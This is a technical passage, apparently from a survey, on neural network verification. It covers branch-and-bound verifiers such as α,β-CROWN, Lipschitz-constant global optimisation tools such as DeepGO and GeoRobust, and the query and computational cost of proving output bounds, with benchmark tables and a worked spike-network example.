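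They compared this optimiser with MIPVerify and with the approach of calling ordinary Marabou repeatedly to halve the interval. With two hours per question, the numbers solved were:

| Question | Total | MIPVerify | Marabou optimiser | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output, aircraft taxiing networks | 180 | 180 | 126 | 120 |
| Largest output, ACAS Xu | 180 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Smallest harmful input change, ACAS Xu | 225 | 138 | 174 | 123 |
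| Smallest harmful input change, digit classifiers | 200 | 61 | 14 | 29 |

Of the two exact approaches, building optimisation into the search beat repeated halving on three of the four sets. For the questions about the largest output, the researchers also ran three gradient searches, which typically took less than a second. Their results were often close to the exact maximum but sometimes fell well short of it.

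### Bounding many cases quickly

Solving a linear program for each of millions of cases is slow, so α,β-CROWN bounds the cases in large batches on a graphics processor, using the backward substitution described in the previous section. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, and the β for multipliers that bring in the information from each split. If a case fixes a neuron off, the neuron's input z is at most 0, so −βz is at least 0 for any β ≥ 0, and an upper bound on the output stays valid when −βz is added to it. The added term can also cancel other terms during substitution, and gradient steps find the β that gives the tightest bound. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool also adds inequalities that link several neurons, and switches to a mixed-integer program for some smaller networks.

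To save time, earlier versions computed the limits of the hidden neurons once and kept them for every case. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, found a cheap way to update them. A linear bound often proves the property for part of a case even when it fails for the whole. Suppose the property is that g stays below 3, and take the case from x = 0.5 to 1. CROWN's standard lines give

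g(x) ≤ 4.5 − 7(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is below 3 whenever x exceeds about 0.714, so that part of the interval needs no further work. The verifier can clip the interval to [0.5, 0.714] and compute tighter bounds there. A second round lowers the upper end to about 0.585.

With many inputs, the inequality that marks the unproved part cuts across the box at an angle. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that still contains the unproved part, then recalculates the neurons' limits from stored linear bounds. Complete clipping uses the inequality itself to tighten the limits of selected neurons. For one inequality g·x + h ≤ 0 and one neuron with lower bound a·x + c, where g and a are now lists of coefficients, it finds

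the maximum over β ≥ 0 of the minimum over the box of a·x + c + β(g·x + h).

The inner minimum has a simple formula, so the method only has to find one number, β, however many inputs there are. It sorts the values of β at which the slope changes and picks the best one. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test inside the verifier, a commercial linear-programming solver took 2.47 seconds per round, even when limited to ten iterations, while the new method took 0.0028 seconds and was about as accurate.

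Fewer cases did not always mean less time:

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control systems) | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

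On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases, yet the tool verified the same 40 properties. On nn4sys, complete clipping more than doubled the running time compared with relaxed clipping. Its advantage was clearer on harder problems. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days on a drone controller. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 hours with complete clipping. On a larger version of the problem, it finished only with complete clipping.

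### Choosing what to split

The order of splits can matter more than the quality of each bound. Splitting g first at 0, the midpoint of the interval, lowers the upper bound only from 1,499 to about 1,000. Splitting first at 0.5 instead lowers it to 4.493, because most of the looseness comes from the neurons that form the spike.

Verifiers usually estimate the effect of each possible split with a quick calculation. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN, filtered smart branching, shortlists promising neurons and computes the bounds that would follow from splitting each one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two levels of trial splits. Because this takes a lot of computation, the method uses it only near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice makes both halves of the search harder.

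In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become stable after a trial split. If *a* neurons become stable in one branch and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Five in each branch gives 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other gives 0.8, so for the same total, a balanced split scores higher. Trial splits can also produce facts that hold for the whole problem. For example, a neuron that is on in both branches is always on and never needs splitting.

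Lookahead's largest gain was 57%, on a benchmark built from patterns of neuron activity, where Marabou solved 47 of 235 questions instead of 30. Most other gains were much smaller, and in two comparisons on digit classifiers, lookahead solved slightly fewer questions. In α,β-CROWN, which already looked one level ahead, the new rule solved two more questions across six benchmarks and was about 15 to 24% faster on proofs that needed branching. The overhead slowed easy questions, one of which took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, but the time for one hard question fell from 538 seconds to 66.

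For activations other than ReLU, a verifier must choose where to split a neuron's input range as well as which neuron to split. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on both sides, but no single split does this for a sine curve. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two sides. It calculates these points in advance for many pairs of input limits and stores them in a table. This took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model. To choose the neuron, GenBaB reuses stored linear bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound.

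The researchers tested GenBaB on image classifiers, after removing properties that were too easy or had known counterexamples. For a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN without branching proved 4 of 100 properties, and GenBaB proved 60. Most of the gain came from the new rule for choosing which neuron to branch on, which raised the number proved from 9 with simple midpoint branching to 56. The stored splitting points added the last 4.

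GenBaB also handles products and divisions, so it works on LSTMs and vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. On one small vision transformer, the number of proofs rose from 1 to 49 out of a possible 67. Splitting only the ReLUs in that network gave 47, so support for other operations accounts for little of the improvement. In a power-grid application that combined a network with the equations for electricity flow, GenBaB proved all 22 properties that had no known counterexample, compared with 16 without branching.

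### How searching helps proving

Many verifiers search for a counterexample before trying to prove a property, because a proof attempt is wasted if one is easy to find. α,β-CROWN starts with a gradient attack, then tries a single round of bounds, and branches only if both fail. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV runs the network on a fixed number of inputs before attempting a proof.

Search also helps after branching begins, because in an optimisation problem each better output it finds raises the value that an open case must beat. Without the value 2.501 from the tip of the spike, branch and bound could not discard the case from x = 0.501 to 1.

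E-Globe, a verifier that Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of the same name, puts more effort into this side of the problem. It looks for the smallest margin, so any margin it finds is an upper bound on the minimum. To find one, it writes each unstable ReLU with two non-negative numbers p and q:

z = p − q, ReLU(z) = p, and pq = 0.

Since the product is zero, at least one of the two numbers must be zero, which reproduces the on and off states without a whole-number variable. A solver for smooth nonlinear problems can then search for a low margin. It may stop at a local minimum, but any solution that satisfies this constraint exactly corresponds to a real run of the network. In practice the solver allows the product to be slightly above zero, so it is sensible to check the input it returns by running the network on it. β-CROWN supplies the lower bounds, and the search stops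 when the gap is at most a chosen ε.

On 100 image questions with pixel changes of up to 0.01, the margins this search found were within 0.0005 of the true minimum on average, compared with 0.17 for a standard gradient attack. The attack took about 0.002 seconds, whereas E-Globe's search took up to 30 seconds on questions with fewer than about 180 unstable neurons. There is less evidence for the whole method. Li and colleagues report speed-ups of two to three orders of magnitude over mixed-integer programming, depending on ε, but they demonstrate the full loop of bounding and branching on only one question.

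Branch and bound can also use ideas from black-box search to choose which case to examine next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, by Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, introduces Oliva, which gives priority to cases that seem likely to contain a counterexample. A case scores higher if its bound violates the property by more, and if it has already been split many times, since loose bounds are then a less likely reason for a failed proof. One version of Oliva always follows the highest score. The other adapts simulated annealing to move between branches of the proof tree instead of between inputs, accepting some unpromising moves early on and fewer as a "temperature" falls. Neither version discards a case without proof, so both remain sound and complete.

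Across 690 robustness questions, the greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version 510 in a single run, so the added randomness did not help overall. The baseline, which took cases in the order they arose, solved 276. Oliva was up to 81 times faster than this baseline on individual questions, but the median speedup was about twofold. Most of the benefit came when a counterexample existed. To prove that a property holds, a verifier must close every branch, so visiting them in a different order saves little. α,β-CROWN solved 307, but the test ran on an eight-core processor without the graphics hardware it was designed to use.

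### Completeness and timeouts

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it solves each fully split case exactly. There are finitely many neurons, each needs at most one split, and a case with every neuron fixed as active or inactive is a linear program. Sines and products remain nonlinear after any number of splits, but repeated splitting can still make the bounds tight enough to settle a property that holds or fails by a clear margin. If the true minimum margin is exactly zero, the bounds may approach zero forever without reaching it.

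In practice, time often runs out before the search finishes. An optimiser that stops early still proves that the maximum is at least the highest output found, and at most the larger of that output and the highest upper bound among the open cases. If it stopped work on g after the split at 0.5, and had run the network only at x = 1, it would have proved that the maximum lies between 1 and 4.493. Similarly, a lower bound on the minimum has to use the smallest lower bound over all the cases. The pseudocode printed for E-Globe takes the largest instead, which would be unsound. For the three final cases of g, it would give a lower bound of 0.502, although g falls to 0.

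The interval answers a yes-or-no question only if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Stopping the search on g at the same point would prove that g never reaches 5 but leave open whether it reaches 3. Many verifiers report only a timeout in such cases, even when they have computed bounds that would show how close they were to a proof.

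## Global optimisation with a Lipschitz constant

Branch and bound can use a Lipschitz constant K instead of layer rules to bound the output in each case, since K limits how far the output can move between queried inputs. Ruan and colleagues use this idea in DeepGO, a tool that computes output ranges. Almost any network can be queried, but it is much harder to find a K that is both valid and small enough to be useful.

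### The sawtooth bound

Let w(x) be the output as a function of a single input x, and suppose we have run the network at y. By the definition of K,

w(y) − K|x − y| ≤ w(x) ≤ w(y) + K|x − y|.

The graph of the left-hand side is an upside-down V whose peak touches w at y. Each query adds another such V, and since w lies above all of them, it also lies above the highest of them at each x. The combined lower bound looks like the edge of a saw, touching w at every queried point and dipping in between. Between two neighbouring queries y₁ and y₂, with y₁ < y₂, the lines meet at

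x = (y₁ + y₂)/2 − (w(y₂) − w(y₁))/(2K),

where the bound has the value

z = (w(y₁) + w(y₂))/2 − K(y₂ − y₁)/2.

The lowest z over all the gaps is a proved lower bound on the minimum of w, and the lowest output found so far is an upper bound. DeepGO next queries the point with the lowest z, which replaces that dip with two shallower ones. The search stops when the two bounds differ by at most a chosen tolerance ε. To find a maximum, we reverse the signs, so the teeth point upwards, and query the highest tip each time.

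On the spike network g with K = 2001, queries at −1 and 1 both return 1, and the lines from them meet at x = 0, at a height of 2002. The query at 0 returns 0, which lowers the bound to 1001. The search must continue until the gaps between queries are 0.001 to 0.002 wide, because a wider gap could contain another spike that is equally steep but higher. This takes about 1,500 queries, after which the proved maximum is just above 2.501. A larger K would also be valid but would require more queries.

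### Searching over several inputs

With two inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. It defines

φ(x₁) = the minimum of w(x₁, x₂) over x₂,

and searches for the minimum of φ, which depends on only one input. The same K is valid for φ: moving x₁ by a distance t changes w by at most Kt for every x₂, so the lowest of those values also changes by at most Kt. But each value of φ requires a complete search over x₂. Every further input adds another level, so if each search takes 100 queries, three inputs take a million. An adaptive version keeps all the one-dimensional searches open and continues the most promising one.

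The inner searches stop at a tolerance, so the outer search receives slightly inaccurate values of φ. Ruan and colleagues show that these errors add from level to level rather than multiply. However, their definition of a correct answer only requires that the reported interval extend no more than ε beyond the true range at either end, so an interval inside the range also qualifies. To get an outer bound, either each inner search must pass on its proved bound instead of the best output it found, or the final interval must be widened by the total error.

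### Calculating K from the weights

The simplest way to obtain K is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them. For Euclidean distance, the constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Biases don't affect the product, because they add the same vector for every input. ReLU and tanh have slopes of at most 1, so they contribute a factor of 1. Ruan and colleagues use ½ for sigmoid, which is safe but larger than necessary, because the slope of sigmoid never exceeds ¼.

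For g, the weights into the hidden layer are 1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, so their norm is √5. The output weights have a norm of about 4,899. The product of the two norms is 10,954, more than five times the true Lipschitz constant. With this product as the constant and a tolerance of 0.1, the search for the maximum would need about 8,200 queries instead of 1,500.

The product is too large because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible and that these effects reinforce one another. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of y = ReLU(1000x) followed by ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but y is never negative, so the output is always zero and the true constant is 0. The paper also cites earlier experiments on larger networks in which the product was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

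Part of the excess comes from how the weights are scaled. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it changes the norms but not the network's output. For g, the best scaling reduces the product of the norms to 8,002. Kuang and colleagues used rescaling to lower the product from 26.78 to 21.94 for a digit classifier with three layers of up to 100 neurons, which took 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method, gave a bound of 17.88 in just under five minutes.

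ECLipsE builds on LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. Take two inputs to the network that differ by Δx. For one neuron, let Δz be the resulting difference before the activation function and Δa the difference after it. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so Δa lies between 0 and Δz, and therefore

Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest K such that

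K²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δw‖² ≥ 2 Σ λΔa(Δz − Δa)

for all possible values of Δx and the Δa, where the weights determine each Δz and the output difference Δw. In any real pair of runs the right-hand side is at least zero, so the left-hand side is too, which proves that K is valid. Finding the best K and multipliers is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers handle small problems of this kind well.

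LipSDP gives a bound of 4,001 for g, which is the tightest bound any method could give without using the biases. With different biases, the unit with output weight −4000 could switch on after the other two spike units instead of between them, and the slope of the network would reach 1 + 2000 + 2000 = 4,001.

| Method | K for g |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 10,954 |
| Product after the best rescaling | 8,002 |
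| LipSDP | 4,001 |
| Exact value | 2,001 |

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest method that runs in polynomial time, but reports that it has severe difficulties on deep and wide networks. ECLipsE replaces LipSDP's single large matrix condition with a series of small problems, one per layer, so its running time grows linearly with depth.

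Computing the smallest valid K exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all networks. For ReLU networks, one approach is to use branch and bound over the neurons' on and off states, since the constant of each fully split case is the norm of a single matrix. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extends this approach to other piecewise linear activations, such as MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values. If it stops early, it still returns proved upper and lower bounds on K. On small networks trained on tables of data, the results included:

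| Network | Layer product | LipSDP | Exact K | Time for exact K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 min |
| Wine quality, ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Bike sharing, ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 10.9 h |

The LipSDP value for bike sharing is below the exact constant, so it is not a valid upper bound. It came from the LipSDP variant meant to be the most accurate; the other two did not converge. The same variant gave too small a value for the wine network (1.30), so the table shows a different variant's result for that network. A search that used either of these low values could report a false outer bound, even though LipSDP calculated them from the network's weights.

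The exact method took almost 11 hours on a network with 47 neurons, including outputs, and did not finish within 12 hours on a wine network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons. It examines the same on and off states as an exact calculation of the output range, so it makes little sense to run it for a single range question. It is easier to justify if many questions can reuse the same K.

### Constants for part of the input set

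A network may be steep in one place and almost flat elsewhere, so a constant for a smaller region can be much lower. On g, interval propagation shows that all three spike units are off for x up to 0.5 and on for x above 0.502. The constant is 1 in both of these regions and 2001 between them. Four queries, at −1, 0.5, 0.502 and 1, then give:

| x runs from | Local K | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|---|
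| −1 to 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.502 | 2001 | 2.502 |
| 0.502 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four queries prove that the maximum is at most 2.502, whereas the search with a single constant needed about 1,500 for a similar result. The difference comes from the biases, which show where the steep part is.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) applies the same principle to deep networks. Layer by layer, it uses the constants found so far to bound each neuron's input over a ball around a chosen point. These bounds narrow the range of slopes the neuron can have, which tightens the constant for the next layer. Because numerical solvers can fail, the method checks the matrix condition after each step and uses a formula instead if it does not hold.

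Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, for which the layer product was about 3 × 10¹⁰. The gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015, which is a lower bound on any valid constant. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the calculated constant fell by many orders of magnitude and came close to this bound. The advantage disappears for large balls, for which they recommend a global method.

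A local constant can sometimes prove robustness from a single query. If a classifier's scores have a joint Lipschitz constant K and the margin at an input is m, the class cannot change within a distance of m/(√2K). The factor √2 is there because the correct score can fall while a rival score rises. With K = 10, the cat photograph with a margin of 0.5 would keep its class under any change of Euclidean length up to 0.035. On a digit classifier trained to be smooth, local constants gave guaranteed distances that were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the layer product.

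All of these calculations need the weights and a bound on the slope of every activation function. For a given K, the number of queries DeepGO makes does not depend on the number of layers or neurons. Ruan and colleagues stress that this is true of the search as a whole, but larger networks take longer to run, and their calculated constants are often looser.

### Estimating K from observed slopes

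DeepGO also has an option that avoids the weights. After each query it sets

K = η × the steepest slope between neighbouring queries,

where η is a chosen factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that the search still converges, because the observed slopes approach the steepest true slope as the queries fill the interval.

The slope between two queried points can never exceed the smallest valid K, and η is a guess at how far below it the observed slopes are. Suppose the search on g starts with queries at −1, 0 and 1. The steepest observed slope is 1, so with η = 2 the search uses K = 2:

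| New queries | Calculated upper bound on g |
|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 1.5 |
| ±0.75 | 1.125 |
| ±0.5625, ±0.9375 | 1.032 |

None of these queries falls on the spike, so every observed slope is still 1 and K remains 2. The highest output found is 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search stops after nine queries and wrongly certifies that g never exceeds 1.032, when its maximum is 2.501.

A smaller tolerance would not help. The gap from 0 to 0.5625, which contains the spike, now has a calculated upper bound of 0.844, while the gaps next to −1 and 1 always have bounds above 1, however narrow they become. Each query goes where the calculated bound is highest, so the search keeps returning to the two ends and never samples the gap containing the spike. The convergence argument requires the queries to eventually fill the whole interval, which does not happen here. Even where the argument holds, it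 applies only in the limit, so it does not guarantee that the bound from a finite run is sound.

The same problem is known outside neural network analysis. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that without sampling every input, one can estimate only a lower confidence bound on the constant, not an upper bound. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) similarly notes that estimates based on observed slopes approach the true constant but never bound it from above after finitely many samples. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor is an old remedy, but *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) includes a test function designed to make it fail. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating the constant from random points becomes harder as the input dimension grows, whatever the function.

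An estimate of the Lipschitz constant K can still guide a search well, but the upper bound on the maximum is then guaranteed only if the estimate is at least as large as the network's true constant, which cannot be verified from queries alone.

### DeepGO's experiments

In 2018, Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Sherlock and Reluplex on networks with two inputs, each varying from 0 to 10:

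| Layers | Neurons | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, and its time did not rise steadily with the number of neurons. Its times are not directly comparable with those of the other two tools. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepGO on a laptop but copied the other times from the Sherlock paper, where they were measured on a 23-core workstation. They also trained their own six networks on the Sherlock paper's data, so the tools did not analyse networks with identical weights. The networks had only two inputs, which especially favours nested search. The DeepGO paper gives no values of K for these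 runs, so it is unclear whether DeepGO's intervals were outer bounds, as Sherlock's were.

They also tested seven digit classifiers with between 5 and 19 layers. The images had 14 × 14 pixels, and only eight pixels could vary. For one image of a zero, the network's original confidence was 99.95%, and DeepGO reported a range of 74.36% to 99.98%. Since the confidences of all classes add up to 100%, the network could not predict any other class if the lower limit was correct. On an image of a nine, another network's confidence fell to 1.8% and the network classified the changed image as an eight, which is a counterexample regardless of K.

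### DeepAgn and GeoRobust

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) introduced DeepAgn in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*. It uses the same nested search and again estimates K from observed slopes. Because it needs only the network's confidence values, it also works on recurrent networks and on mixtures of recurrent and convolutional layers. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues prove that recurrent networks are Lipschitz continuous for bounded inputs of fixed length. The proof shows that a valid K exists, but it doesn't show that the estimated K is valid.

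DeepAgn repeats the range calculation to find the largest safe radius, within which no change to the input alters the class. The paper compares it with POPQORN, which bounds recurrent networks layer by layer. For an LSTM that read digit images in 28 steps, DeepAgn reported an average safe radius of 0.65 in 512 seconds, and POPQORN reported 0.03 in 532 seconds. POPQORN's loose bounds may explain much of the difference. But too small a K also increases the radius DeepAgn reports, so a larger radius may be unsound rather than better.

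In its own tests, DeepAgn reported a false safe radius when K was fixed at 0.1. It found the correct radius when K was 1 or above, but larger values took more iterations. The running time also grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change, so the speech example varied only a handful of the 8,000 values in each recording.

Another way to keep the input dimension small is to vary the parameters of an image transformation instead of the pixels. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called GeoRobust. The tool searches over rotation, scaling, and horizontal and vertical translation, so there are at most four inputs, whatever the size of the image. It looks for the lowest margin with a version of DIRECT, an algorithm published by Donald Jones and colleagues in 1993 for Lipschitz optimisation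 when K is unknown.

DIRECT divides the search space into boxes and queries the centre of each. For a box of size σ whose centre has margin ℓ, a given K would give a lower bound of ℓ − Kσ. DIRECT divides the box if at least one positive K would give it the lowest bound of all the boxes and allow a worthwhile improvement on the best value found. Small values of K favour boxes whose centres have low margins, and large values favour large boxes. Every round divides at least one of the largest boxes, so the queries eventually fill the space, which DeepGO's search with an estimated K does not guarantee.

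On g, this procedure would eventually reach the spike, but it could not determine when it had searched finely enough. GeoRobust also limits how many times it can divide each dimension, and its experiments include limits of five and seven. Five divisions into thirds allow queries at 243 points of g, none of which is on the spike. Seven divisions allow queries at 2,187 points, two of which are on the spike.

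GeoRobust estimates a lower bound on the margin. It takes the lowest value found and subtracts the steepest observed slope times the size of the box around the point where that value occurred. Wang and colleagues state that this bound is valid if the box contains the true minimum. The observed slope must also be steep enough for that box. GeoRobust counts an image as "verified" if the estimated bound is positive, although the queries alone cannot establish either condition.

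GeoRobust performed well as a search in a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The test allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. GeoRobust counted 46% of the images as robust for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. A grid search gave the same figure, while random sampling gave 49% because it missed some counterexamples. GeoRobust took an average of 4.5 seconds per image with all four inputs. Its agreement with the grid search is good evidence that it finds bad transformations, although a grid search can also miss a narrow spike.

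Wang and colleagues also ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including several vision transformers, for which they rely on other work to establish Lipschitz continuity. The most robust was a large version of BEiT, a vision transformer, which classified 85.6% of the unaltered images correctly and 65.6% under the worst transformations GeoRobust found. The estimated bound remained positive for 58.2%. ResNet50 classified 54.0% correctly under the worst transformations found, and its estimated bound remained positive for 31.1%, so many images had neither a counterexample nor a positive bound.

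*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies Lipschitz search to an image transformation, such as a rotation or shift, instead of the network. The formula for how each pixel changes under the transformation is known, so its Lipschitz constant need not be estimated from samples. The method samples some transformations and fits several linear bounds to each pixel's value. These bounds hold at the samples but may fail between them, so a Lipschitz branch and bound search computes an upper limit on the violation, and the method shifts the bounds by that amount. An architecture-based verifier then analyses the network over the resulting set of images. The combination resolved up to 32% more verification cases than earlier methods.

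## The cost of a guarantee in queries, neurons and input dimension

The work needed to prove a bound depends on what information about the network is available to the method. A search given only a Lipschitz constant K must query densely enough to rule out spikes between the queried points, and in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the input dimension. An architecture-based method can detect the spikes from the weights, but it may have to check a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

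### Continuity alone is not enough

As the comparison of g with the absolute value of x showed, a narrow spike can hide between queries. The same argument works for every function f that a method knows only to be continuous. Suppose the method makes n queries, choosing each one in light of the earlier outputs, and reports that f never exceeds U. Pick any allowed input p that it did not query, let r be the distance from p to the nearest query, and define

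f*(x) = f(x) + H · max(0, 1 − ‖x − p‖/r).

The added spike is zero at a distance of r or more from p, so f* equals f at every queried point and the method would return U for f* too. But f*(p) = f(p) + H, which is above U if H is large enough. Since f* is also continuous, the method's bound is false for a function it was supposed to handle, however large n is.

Choosing queries at random does not avoid the problem. If a spike could be in any of M non-overlapping places, a run of n queries can hit at most n of them, so there is at least one place that the method hits with probability at most n/M. When M is much larger than n, the method almost always misses a spike in that place.

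Knowing that f is a ReLU network doesn't help either if its weights can be arbitrarily large, because a ReLU network can compute a spike over d inputs with two neurons for each |xᵢ − pᵢ| and one to combine them.

### Counting queries when K is known

A Lipschitz constant limits how steep a spike can be, so a tall spike must be wide. Suppose f has d input coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm). We want to bound the maximum of f to within ε.

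Cut each side of the cube into m equal parts and query the centre of each of the mᵈ small cubes. Every input is within 1/(2m) of a centre, so the true maximum is at most K/(2m) above the highest output found. This error is no more than ε if m is at least K/(2ε), so a grid of

(K/2ε)ᵈ

queries is enough, after rounding K/2ε up to a whole number.

In the worst case, no method can give the guarantee with fewer than (K/2ε)ᵈ queries. Suppose every query returns 0. The inputs within ε/K of a query fill a cube of volume at most (2ε/K)ᵈ. With fewer than (K/2ε)ᵈ queries, these cubes have a total volume below 1, so some input p lies outside all of them. A spike of slope K centred on p can then rise above ε without changing any query's result. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) cites a 2003 work by Yurii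 Nesterov for this kind of worst-case bound.

With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, K/2ε is 10, and each additional input multiplies the count by ten:

| Example | Free inputs | Queries | Time at a million queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGO's comparison with Sherlock | 2 | 100 | 0.0001 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 s |
| Eight pixels of a digit image | 8 | 10⁸ | 100 s |
| A whole CIFAR image | 3,072 | 10³⁰⁷² | 10³⁰⁶⁶ s |

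CIFAR is a collection of small photographs with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 inputs per image. K = 2 is optimistic for inputs of this size, because in the maximum norm K must be at least the sum of the absolute slopes for all the inputs. With K = 2, the average absolute slope per colour value could be at most about 0.00065.

Restricting the inputs to a smaller box avoids an exponential number of queries only if the box is small enough. If each input varies over a width w, a single query at the centre is enough as long as Kw/2 is at most ε. Above that limit, no query can be within ε/K of two corners of the box, so even a constant function needs at least one query for each of the 2ᵈ corners. For a CIFAR image, 2ᵈ is about 10⁹²⁵.

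For the spike network g, the input interval has width 2 and K is 2001, so a uniform grid with ε = 0.1 needs about 20,000 queries. The sawtooth search in the previous section needed about 1,500 because, once it has found an output near 2.501, it can leave wider gaps wherever g is much lower.

### Finding a maximum and certifying it

Bachoc and colleagues worked out how the number of queries needed depends on the function. In their setting, a method is given K, and after each query it returns the best input found so far and an error certificate, which is an upper limit on how far the best output found could be below the true maximum. The certificate must be valid for every function with Lipschitz constant K, not just the one being queried.

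They proved that the number of queries needed to bring the certificate down to ε is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ,

where the integral runs over all allowed inputs. An upper bound of this form for one input dates from 1991, and its extension to several inputs had been an open problem since then.

The fraction inside the integral measures how densely the method must query around x. Where f(x) is far below the maximum, only a tall and therefore wide spike could change the answer, so a few queries can rule it out. As f(x) gets close to the maximum, a spike of height ε is enough to change it, and the fraction rises towards 1/εᵈ. The functions that need the most queries therefore stay close to their maximum over much of the input set. For a constant function, the first query finds the maximum, but Bachoc and colleagues point out that certifying it takes about (K/ε)ᵈ queries.

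For g, we can calculate the cost directly. Between two queries a distance h apart, both with outputs near v, the sawtooth bound rises to about v + Kh/2. This must not exceed 2.501 + 0.1, so h can be at most 2(2.601 − v)/K. Adding up the gaps over the whole interval gives

(K/2) ∫ dx / (2.601 − g(x)) ≈ 970 queries.

Someone who knew the formula for g could find its maximum with one query at x = 0.501. To certify the maximum from queries and K alone, they would still need about 970, because the certificate has to exclude every other function that fits the same data. Knowing g in advance would save only about a third of the 1,500 queries that the sawtooth search makes. Proving the weaker claim that g never exceeds 5 takes fewer queries, about 450 if they are well placed.

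The lower bound that Bachoc and colleagues proved is similar. It holds for each function separately and covers every certified algorithm, including one written for that function. However, it contains the factor (1 − K₀/K)ᵈ, where K₀ is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant. If K is twice K₀, the factor is 1/2 for one input but 1/256 for eight, so the bound weakens as the number of inputs grows. If K equals K₀, the factor is zero, and some functions then need very few queries to certify. For f(x) = Kx between 0 and 1, queries at the two ends determine the maximum exactly, because the upper line from x = 0 never rises above K.

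Choosing the queries also takes time. With several inputs, the sawtooth search must solve a difficult geometric problem to find its next query. Bachoc and colleagues expect its running time to grow as a power of the number of queries, with an exponent that increases with d. They use a simpler method that divides the cube into cells and queries their centres, always splitting the cell with the highest possible output, given K. This method's running time for n queries is only about n log n.

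### The cost of using the weights

A single pass of interval propagation or CROWN takes polynomial time, even for a whole image, but finding the exact output range of a ReLU network is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for finding it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

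Ruan and colleagues show the connection with a network built from a 3-SAT formula. Such a formula is a list of clauses, for example "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The network has one input per variable, with positive values for true and negative values for false. For the example clause, it computes

ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(c),

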